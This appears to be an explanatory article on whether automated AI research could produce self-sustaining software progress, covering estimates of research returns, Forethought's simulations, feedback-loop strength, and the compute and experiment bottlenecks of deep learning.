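Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. Forethought works out a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in ten months even though progress slows throughout. Forethought thinks this might roughly match a year of current progress from hardware, spending and software combined. With *r* at 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The two cases differ enormously after a year, but an observer who saw only the first two doublings would have little evidence for telling which case applied.

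### How researchers have estimated the returns

*r* relates research effort to results no matter who does the research, so researchers can estimate it from the history of human research. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI did this in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and both of Forethought's papers build on their figures. The basic method compares how fast a kind of software has become more efficient with how fast the number of researchers in that field has grown.

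The most important estimate here comes from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Its central value of *r* is 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also reports central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an *r* of about 4. It advises particular caution about this figure.

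These estimates are weak. The range for computer vision includes values above and below 1, so even the best data do not establish whether progress would speed up. Counting researchers also does not measure how good they are or what equipment they have. For language models, the systems most likely to automate research, Forethought could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that *r* was at least as high as for vision.

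Computing power grew throughout the period, which may explain part of the improvement in algorithms. Suppose that efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. The ratio of the two growth rates (on a logarithmic scale) gives an *r* of 1.6. But if researchers also had far more compute for experiments, so that total research effort tripled, *r* is only 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4 under historical conditions, and they lower it to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

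In a second Forethought paper, the source of the headroom estimates above, Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from the vision figure and adjust it in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers find further gains after training | × 1.45 | 4 |
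| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as the software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment depends on how Forethought measures software. It counts a change as one doubling if the change helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. A model trained with twice the effective compute is more capable as well as cheaper, and Forethought judges this to be worth about two doublings. The estimates were 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If Forethought had used 1.7 and kept every other step in proportion, *r* would have been 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold. Without the adjustment, *r* would have been about 0.6.

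The factor of 9/16 has a firmer basis. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance on image recognition, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9. That measure leaves out methods that help only at scales nobody had tried before, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would be unable to reach such new scales.

An appendix to the same paper counts only gains in the efficiency of running AI systems, to try to avoid the conversion from capability. It estimates an *r* of 1 to 2 and concludes that a value above 1 still seems fairly likely. But this estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which all lower the result. Applying them in the same proportions would give about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for an *r* above 1 on fixed chips therefore depends heavily on how much extra research a more capable model can do, which is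 the part with the least data.

### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden use these estimates to simulate what happens once AI can do all the research at an AI company. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as able as that researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. They also assume that the company's compute stays constant from then on.

Automation first causes a sudden jump in the pace of software progress, which Forethought estimates at 2 to 32 times the earlier pace, with a median of 8. The estimate draws partly on a survey of five researchers, who expected AI progress overall to be 2 to 20 times as fast, and partly on a formula that assumes labour and compute each account for half of software progress. Under this formula, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, because much of their work overlaps, and having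 them think 30 times faster multiplies it by another 5.5, for a total of about 15. Forethought chose a lower median partly because less capable AI systems will already have made some of the easier discoveries by then.

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold jump shortens the next doubling to about 11 days. The feedback loop then determines the length of each later doubling according to the formula above, with *r* starting between 0.4 and 3.6 and falling linearly to zero at the software's limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from there. At the central values, the feedback loop raises the peak pace to only about 1.3 times the pace just after the jump.

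Forethought runs the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. It estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone will produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20 per cent that it will produce more than ten. As in the headroom estimates, a year of progress means a tenfold rise in effective compute, so three years' worth is a thousandfold rise. Forethought says it does not have much confidence in the specific numbers.

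The size of the initial jump largely explains these odds. Since Forethought credits software with half of recent progress, three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. A sixfold jump in the pace of software research would produce that in one year with no further acceleration. Forethought assumes a jump of between 2 and 32 times, with each doubling in that range equally likely, which gives a 60 per cent chance of a jump at least that large. Ten years of overall progress in one year would require a twentyfold jump, which has a 17 per cent chance. The full simulation, which includes feedback, gives 57 and 18 per cent before rounding. The feedback speeds progress up in some runs and lets it slow down in others, and these effects roughly cancel out over a full year.

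The feedback loop matters much more for short bursts of progress. Forethought's model gives a 41 per cent chance of three years of progress within four months, compared with 21 per cent from the initial jump alone. Ten years of progress in four months would require a sixtyfold speed-up. No initial jump in the model's range is that large, but 12 per cent of the simulation runs still reach ten years of progress in that time. In those runs, *r* starts high and the limit is far away.

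A variant that starts with the software of 2025 and builds up AI's contribution over five years gives a 59 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year, and a 32 per cent chance of ten. Its central starting value for *r* is 1.7, because the later losses have not yet occurred, and it leaves more room for improvement. The one-year odds are weak evidence of whether AI research is self-sustaining, because a large enough one-off jump produces the same numbers.

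### How strong the loop is today

People still do much of the research at every AI laboratory, so a second question is how strong the feedback loop already is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this by multiplying three numbers:

*loop strength = returns to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of efficiency*

If the product is above 1, a small improvement in algorithms leads to a larger one in the next round, and the acceleration is self-sustaining. If it is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

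They take the returns to research to be 1, based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the assumption that research effort also roughly triples each year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues use 6.5 for the capability gain, a figure that comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the compute used to train them. At this value, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and a tenfold increase adds about 15. They assume that better algorithms raise capability just as additional training compute does.

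With those two values, the loop sustains itself if each extra index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The remaining number, the productivity gain per point, has the least evidence. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9 per cent a point, so the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which multiplies research effort by about 1.5 and eventually multiplies efficiency by about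 1.5 again. This return is substantial but smaller than the initial doubling.

Modest changes to the inputs can move the result across the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho of Epoch AI has guessed, the returns to research rise from 1 to 2.1 (the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of 3). The loop strength is then 1.23, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The result crosses the threshold at about 6.5-fold growth a year, well within the range of published estimates. Other plausible changes weaken the loop.

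| Efficiency growth per year | Research effort growth per year | How much AI raises productivity over 16 points | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold | 0.59 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold | 1.23 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 4-fold | 0.84 |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold | 0.29 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold | 0.60 |

Research effort may well be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grows that much faster while efficiency improves at its old pace, the returns to research are lower than 1. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Even a correct figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because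 research needs more than researchers' labour.

Averaging over 16 points could hide a stronger loop at the end of the period. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, when models had become good enough to handle long coding tasks, each of those points would have raised productivity by 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The most useful new evidence would be a randomised trial that gives models a few index points apart to similar research teams and compares what the teams produce.

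### Fast progress without a self-sustaining loop

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI research, similar to the one for epidemics, in which a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. The number compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. When the feedback is immediate and the exponents are constant, it equals λ/β, the *r* of the Jones model.

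Burtsev's version separates the benefit AI could contribute from the share that reaches the next system. Suppose an improvement could make research 12 per cent more productive, but only half of that benefit survives testing. If the improvement also makes further progress 8 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect dies away over successive rounds. If the laboratory improves its testing so that four-fifths of the benefit survives, the number rises to 1.2. Because a laboratory can cross the threshold of 1 in this way without a more capable model, Burtsev argues that no particular level of intelligence marks the start of self-amplifying progress.

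In his basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory can therefore improve its models very quickly while each improvement contributes less than the last, and one just above the threshold can look ordinary for years. A steeper curve on a capability chart is thus poor evidence about this number on its own. For example, METR found that Anthropic has recently been improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that this finding doesn't show how much of the gain comes from faster growth in compute.

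The length of the development cycle also limits the acceleration. Adding research effort cannot make an extra gain multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the gain takes almost two years to double if a cycle lasts six months, and just under four months if it lasts one month.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies the same reasoning to the most extreme case, in which growth reaches infinity in finite time. Ord argues that this cannot happen unless the time round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, and that recent economic models make such growth look easier than it is. In the example above with *r* at 1.2 and λ at 1, the thirtieth doubling would have to take about three and a half days, including all training and testing.

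Shorter training runs can ease this limit. Forethought gives the example of a developer whose training runs take two months and whose algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of three to cut training to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to build a more capable system. When Forethought added this trade-off to its simulation, the probabilities hardly changed. Training time is therefore a weak objection to the idea of making a few years of progress in one year, but it is still a strong objection to an explosion in the strict sense.

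Burtsev also shows how a period of amplification can end. In one version of his model, the difficulty of finding the next improvement is inversely proportional to the remaining headroom. If the reproduction number starts at 2.5 and the benefit of each improvement stays the same, the number falls to 1.25 when half the headroom is gone and to 1 when 60 per cent is gone. After that, improvements continue but no longer reinforce each other. A new research paradigm could extend the headroom and restart the amplification.

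Laboratories that learn from each other can cross the threshold of 1 together even if none would cross it alone. If two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and improvements at each contribute 0.4 to the other, the combined number is 1.1. An estimate for a single company, such as 0.59, could therefore understate the feedback across the industry.

### The case for a much weaker loop

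In a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam concluded from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate, the loop's strength is 0.59 and would need to rise only 1.7-fold. But if the productivity gains from METR's survey replace the fourfold figure in their formula, the loop would have to become about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which is close to Naam's range.

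Part of Naam's case is that AI contributes less to real research than benchmark scores suggest. In OpenAI's internal records for the first seven months of 2026, its models completed 80 per cent of research tasks without help only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would give about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam also notes that in Anthropic's figures Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. Fully automated research would require long chains of such tasks, many of which take people weeks or months.

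Naam also expects diminishing returns. As Smith summarises the argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), each gain in AI capability should produce a smaller increase in the pace of research, so continued acceleration would require exponentially more compute and money. Naam saw no sign that AI progress had sped up. He expects AI systems to become more autonomous, but doubts that even full autonomy would lead to a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough.

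The OpenAI figures are good evidence that full automation had not arrived by July 2026. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a model that needs help with a task can still save a researcher most of the time the task would otherwise take. Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from the benchmark tasks, that better data are needed, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

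Smith's article gives two replies to Naam's position, neither of which recalculates the factor of 5 to 10. One is METR's study of Anthropic, which attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI, although outsiders cannot check the data behind this. The other comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics. He argues that both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, and that both allow AI systems to practise on problems with checkable answers. Because AI went from failing at simple addition to solving a famous open problem within a few years, he expects its research ability to improve just as abruptly. An automated researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would also do about 50 times as much work in a week.

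If Patel is right about research ability, current measurements of the loop will soon be out of date, because they come from systems that still depend on people. But his fiftyfold figure is for a one-off jump. Under Forethought's formula, which allows for the compute that research needs, work done fifty times faster would make software progress roughly seven times faster. That could by itself produce several years of progress in one, but whether the pace then kept rising would still depend on *r*.

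The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, fitted their own model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule out acceleration. In the Jones model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but fully automated research slows down only if β is larger than λ.

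## Why deep-learning research depends on experiments

The Jones model treats research effort as a single quantity. In deep learning, research effort has two main parts: researchers, human or AI, who think of changes, and chips, which run trials to test them. Automating a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would add a great many researchers but no chips, so its rate of progress would depend on how many trials each improvement needs.

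### Why researchers cannot calculate the answer

Researchers know the equations for every step of a training run, but they have no theory that predicts what the finished model will be able to do. Training adjusts billions of weights over and over, and each adjustment depends on the current weights and the next batch of data. Theory can give researchers reason to expect that a change will help, but they can rarely predict how much it will help, or at what model size, without running the training.

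The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is a good example. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple optimiser, was inherently worse for training Transformers than Adam, a more elaborate one. The mathematics of both had been public for years before later work, recounted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that SGD performs almost as well as Adam with the right settings.

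Researchers also cannot try every possible model. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines a model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1. There are 2 to the power of 10 trillion such models. Storing them all with today's technology would need a device far wider than the distance light can have travelled since the Big Bang. Researchers therefore guess, test the guess on a small model, and revise it.

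### One idea, from the first trial to the final model

Suppose a researcher designs a new kind of layer and expects models that use it to learn as much from 25 per cent less text. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training text from different domains, lists the computing it used in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). These figures give a realistic estimate of how much computing each stage of testing the layer would take.

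| Weights in the model | Training text (tokens) | GPU-hours for one run | Smallest trials for the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 billion | 0.2 | 1 |
| 60 million | 2 billion | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 million | 3.2 billion | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 | about 1,200 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1,700 | 8,500 |

The smallest trial takes 12 minutes on one chip and mainly shows whether the code works. If the loss stalls or shoots up, there is probably a bug or a bad setting. A bug can also make the result look too good, for example by including the word the model should predict in its input.

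The researcher then has to make the comparison fair. The new layer may need a different learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. If it is trained with settings that suit the old design, it can perform worse even when the idea is good. A poor idea can also outperform the old design because the researcher tuned it more carefully. Each version therefore needs many runs, with different settings and different random starting weights.

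Runs at 60 and 100 million weights show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with size. The extra compute a design needs can also change with size. In *LinMix*, a design with a newer type of attention layer needed about 1.5 times as many GPU-hours as the standard design at 100 million weights, but only 1.17 times as many at 1 billion, because the overhead did not grow with the model. If the researcher's new layer had the same overhead, then after the 25 per cent saving in text it would need 15 per cent more GPU-hours than the old design at 100 million weights, but 12 per cent fewer at 1 billion. A researcher who stopped after the small trials would therefore reject a layer that saves compute at the larger size.

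A run at 1 billion weights takes about 15 hours on 16 chips, and one at 4 billion takes about two days on 32. These models are good enough for some benchmarks, so the researcher can start to check whether a lower loss brings better answers. The team also combines the new layer with other promising changes, and the gains often overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that a set of improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain together, although their separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold.

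The final model is much larger still. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that pretraining the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, or roughly 90 to 400 million GPU-hours. Developers try to catch problems in smaller "derisking" runs first, but some problems appear only at full size. Nobody trains such a model both with and without the new layer, so even a successful final run does not show what the layer contributed.

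Post-training requires another round of experiments on the finished base model. A Manning textbook estimates that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. The Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models with 7 billion weights before it had a final model.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Scaling laws let researchers skip some of the expensive stages. The simplest kind has the form

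*L = E + k × C^(−α)*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers train models of several sizes and choose *k* and α (alpha) to fit the results. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the excess loss *L* − *E* falls along a straight line, which they extend to the compute of the planned run.

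*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured an α of 0.093 for a modern Transformer and put *E* at 1.9. With that α, ten times the compute cuts the excess loss by 19 per cent. A small model with a loss of 5.3 has an excess loss of 3.4. With 1,000 times the compute, the excess should fall to about 1.8, for a loss of 3.7.

Small experiments can predict the results of larger training runs very well. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was predicting how one training recipe would behave at a larger scale. Choosing between recipes is harder, because a difference that is tiny in small experiments can become large at larger scale.

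Suppose two recipes reach the same loss with 10¹⁶ operations, but α is 0.080 for the old recipe and 0.093 for the new one. With ten times the compute, the new recipe's excess loss is 3 per cent lower than the old one's, a difference that chance or a badly chosen learning rate could easily hide. At 10²² operations, roughly the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the old recipe would need 9.4 times as much compute to match the new one. A laboratory that wants to find such improvements has to measure α precisely or pay for larger runs.

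The best-known failure is the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which led to models that were too large for their data before the Chinchilla study. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the test models, to weights that Kaplan's team had left out of the count, and to a warm-up period that stayed the same length at every scale. The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules give nearly the same efficiency within the range that Kaplan's team tested, and differ substantially only in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that the gap reaches 3.7-fold at about 10²² operations.

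Scaling laws also depend on the data. Two studies that used the same tokenization method on slightly different data found exponents of about 0.09 to 0.11, while the Chinchilla study, which differed in both, found 0.154. A laboratory that changes its data therefore cannot rely on its old scaling curve. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how well small reinforcement-learning trials predict large ones.

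### How much of past progress small trials could have shown

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this on a small Transformer trained with modern methods. Gundlach's team replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They changed the activation function (a simple operation inside each layer), the way the model represents word order, the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range, the learning-rate schedule, and the optimiser.

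Most components gave less than a twofold gain. The learning-rate schedule made almost no difference, and the largest gains came from normalisation and the optimiser. Even after adding the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts, the team could account for only a 76-fold gain at small scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

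The team then trained each design at several sizes, up to about 29 million weights. A Transformer with four old components had nearly the same scaling exponent as a modern one, so the newer components helped about as much at every scale in the experiment. The LSTM had a worse exponent, and needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to about 10²² operations, the advantage of an early Transformer over the LSTM becomes 352-fold.

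Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6 for everything else gives a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain depends on the size of the training run. If the total were 20,000-fold, the Transformer's part would be about 1,250-fold, but the experiments support only the smaller total. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is about 6.5 times as large as the 3,360-fold total, and the difference could come from better data or from many small changes that nobody tested.

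These results rest on a very long extrapolation from tiny models. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. However, the team acknowledges that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. They also ran no experiments on data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most software progress.

Testing ideas requires less compute than the 88 per cent suggests. A 7.9-fold advantage is easy to see in a small trial, so researchers with few chips could have learned that the Transformer was better. They would have greatly underestimated how much better, and they might have given up if it had been harder to tune. A bigger problem would be an idea that performs worse than existing methods in small trials but better in large ones. The paper raises this possibility but has no confirmed example. A central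 question for Josephson in the debate over a software-only explosion is whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and each increase has widened the Transformer's lead over the LSTM without any new invention. A modern mixture-of-experts Transformer appears to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. If a fixed stock of chips stopped training runs from growing, this source of apparent progress would stop too.

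### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could produce self-sustaining acceleration. In Forethought's earlier paper, Eth and Davidson give the usual reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that level.

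If training a model as good as GPT-3 takes 100 units of compute, a laboratory with 10,000 units for experiments can train 100 such models. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, it can train 1,000. But the laboratory's largest models also improve, because they use the same chips and algorithms. A trial with a hundredth of the compute of the largest run still takes as much compute as before. The laboratory can therefore run more experiments on questions that a model of GPT-3's ability can answer, but not on questions that depend on how close the trial is to the largest run.

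A fixed stock of chips would also make the largest runs easier to predict. Until now, laboratories have had to predict the behaviour of runs several times larger than any they had done. With fixed chips, the largest run would be about the same size each time, and researchers could build up experience at that scale. This would have helped with the Kaplan error, which came from extrapolating too far.

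Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could waste less compute by finding bugs before a run starts, stopping runs as soon as the result is clear, and choosing better experiments. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14 per cent of the compute, so eliminating both would allow only about 16 per cent more useful work. Designing the model and tuning its settings took 71 per cent, so choosing better experiments could save far more than avoiding mistakes.

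Research could also move towards methods that need little training, such as better prompts or better software around a finished model. That would allow some progress, but it would not produce a successor to the Transformer. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds may slow progress, and their lower estimate of *r* for fixed chips reflects this.

### How laboratories divide their compute

All the available breakdowns show that final training runs take a small part of the compute that developers spend on research and development.

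| Developer | What the total covers | Total | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spending in 2024 | $5 billion | about 10% |
| MiniMax | Spending, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Spending, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Chip time for Olmo 3 | 8.3 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| Kyutai | Chip time for Moshi, without its text model | about 350 GPU-years | under 4% |

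The OpenAI figure comes from a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which combined press reports of OpenAI's spending with Epoch AI's own estimates of the training cost of each released model. The spending figures come from documents for investors that included a projection for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. If OpenAI spread them over three, the share for final runs would be about 8 per cent instead of 10. The cost of GPT-4.5 adds more uncertainty. Multiplying Epoch AI's highest figures for chips, days and price gives about $1.2 billion, which would still be less than a quarter of the total.

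Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing on the stock exchange. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because those companies can copy what already works. Only MiniMax fits this expectation, and its figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

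Morrison and colleagues measured how much of Olmo 3's compute went to development, including trials. The share was 68.5 per cent in pretraining, 97.5 per cent in mid-training and data mixing, and more than 91 per cent in every stage of post-training. In an earlier project that concentrated on pretraining, it was only about half. The researchers attribute the rise to the larger number of stages, each with its own settings and choices of data.

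New designs need more trials than familiar ones. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculate that developing Moshi's fairly standard text model took 6.5 times the compute of its final training run, while developing the novel speech model took about 40 times. A self-improvement loop that only refined known methods might need only the lower ratio, but one that looked for a replacement for the Transformer would probably need something closer to the higher one. The large runs, 13 per cent of the total, used nearly 89 per cent of the compute.

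Compute spending outside the final runs covers experiments, synthetic data, and models that companies never release. Because chips often sit idle between trials, final runs probably account for a larger share of actual calculation than of spending. The split may also have changed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and coding models now use a rapidly growing share of its research compute.

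The breakdowns show that laboratories find experiments worth buying at today's prices, but not how much progress a laboratory would lose if it ran half as many.

### Why more chips do not always save time

A laboratory with ten times as many chips can test ten times as many ideas at once, but it cannot necessarily test one idea ten times as fast. The updates in a training run must happen in order, because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. Adding chips lets the model process more text per update, but beyond a certain point the extra text barely improves the update.

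Reinforcement learning has a further delay, because a language model writes its answers one token at a time. When the Allen Institute trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3, answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips that update the weights were idle about 75 per cent of the time, waiting for answers, even after extensive engineering to reduce the delay. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the longest answer takes 11 minutes. A thousand rounds, each waiting for an answer that long, would take more than a week, however many chips ran in parallel.

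Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. In *LinMix*, the small runs took less than three hours each, a run at 1 billion weights took about 15 hours, and a run at 4 billion took about 53. The reported experiments used about 34,000 GPU-hours, enough to keep 32 chips busy for 44 days. If each size had to wait for the results of the one below, and there were enough chips to do all the runs of each size at once, the work would take about three days. Adding more chips would shorten that time only if they could make a single run finish sooner.

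Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that standard growth models leave this limit out. In the Jones model, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even when λ is below 1. Trammell's example is a factory where robots build robots. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they would not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in sequence.

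He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the supply of researchers. If the technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it improves only enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

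Suppose the Jones model includes this limit, coordination is the scarcer input, and AI software does all the research. If *r* is 1.2, progress accelerates only if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets at least 78 per cent more researchers work together usefully. An increase of 26 per cent is enough if *r* is 3. Coordination is therefore a serious threat to acceleration if returns to research are barely above the threshold, but a much smaller one if they are high.

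There is little evidence on how fast coordination improves. AI researchers should be easier to organise than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may propose far fewer than a thousand different experiments. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers, rather than poor coordination, has usually held back technology, so history is a poor guide to what a sudden abundance of them would do.

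If the stock of chips is fixed, compute may be scarcer than coordination. A million well-organised AI researchers who share enough compute for 1,000 trials would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Trammell's argument about coordination matters more if chips become plentiful too, but his point about the minimum length of experiments applies either way.

He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language-model program, train more efficiently. If 1,000 agents achieved hardly more than 100, even with better coordination tools, his concern would look justified. The test would be less useful for measuring delays caused by slow experiments, because a small model trains quickly, and agents that work together well on NanoGPT could still spend months waiting for a run at frontier scale.

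### A theorist without chips

A brilliant theorist who had read every published result in deep learning but had no chips to run experiments on could still make real discoveries. Some improvements rearrange a calculation without changing its result. FlashAttention, for example, makes Transformers faster mostly by moving less data in and out of memory. A theorist could prove mathematically that the output stays the same and estimate the speed from the chip's specifications.

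The theorist could also find mistakes in published work. Kaplan and colleagues described how they counted weights, so a careful reader could have noticed which ones they left out and worked out which way the omission would bend the curve. Given the Chinchilla law, the theorist could calculate how much compute the older rule wastes at any scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* does with a formula instead of new training runs.

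For a new architecture, however, the theorist could give reasons to expect a better exponent but would not know whether it was 0.080 or 0.093, a difference that amounts to a factor of 9.4 over six orders of magnitude. The theorist also could not tell how much of the benefit would remain when the architecture was combined with other changes. Reading more would not help where the literature is wrong or has no results. Before anyone had found good settings for SGD, the published results all favored Adam, and a theorist who trusted them would have been wrong.

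Even a small budget of 1,700 GPU-hours would let a theorist test 1,000 candidate changes, with one run each at 100 million weights. If theory can cut the list to ten, each change gets 170 GPU-hours, a hundred times as much, but this helps only if the best idea is still on the list.

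## Whether more research effort can make up for limited computing power

Fully automated research would give a laboratory far more researchers than its chips could run experiments for. According to the compute objection, progress driven by software alone would therefore stall long before the software neared its limits.

The objection rests on three claims. The first is that thinking and experiments are complements in AI research, so a shortage of experiments limits what extra thinking can achieve. The second is that compute grows slowly, or not at all, compared with the number of AI researchers. The third is that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. If these claims are true, the first AI researchers help a great deal by making the laboratory use its chips less wastefully, but later ones add almost nothing, and the pace of progress levels off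 and then falls.

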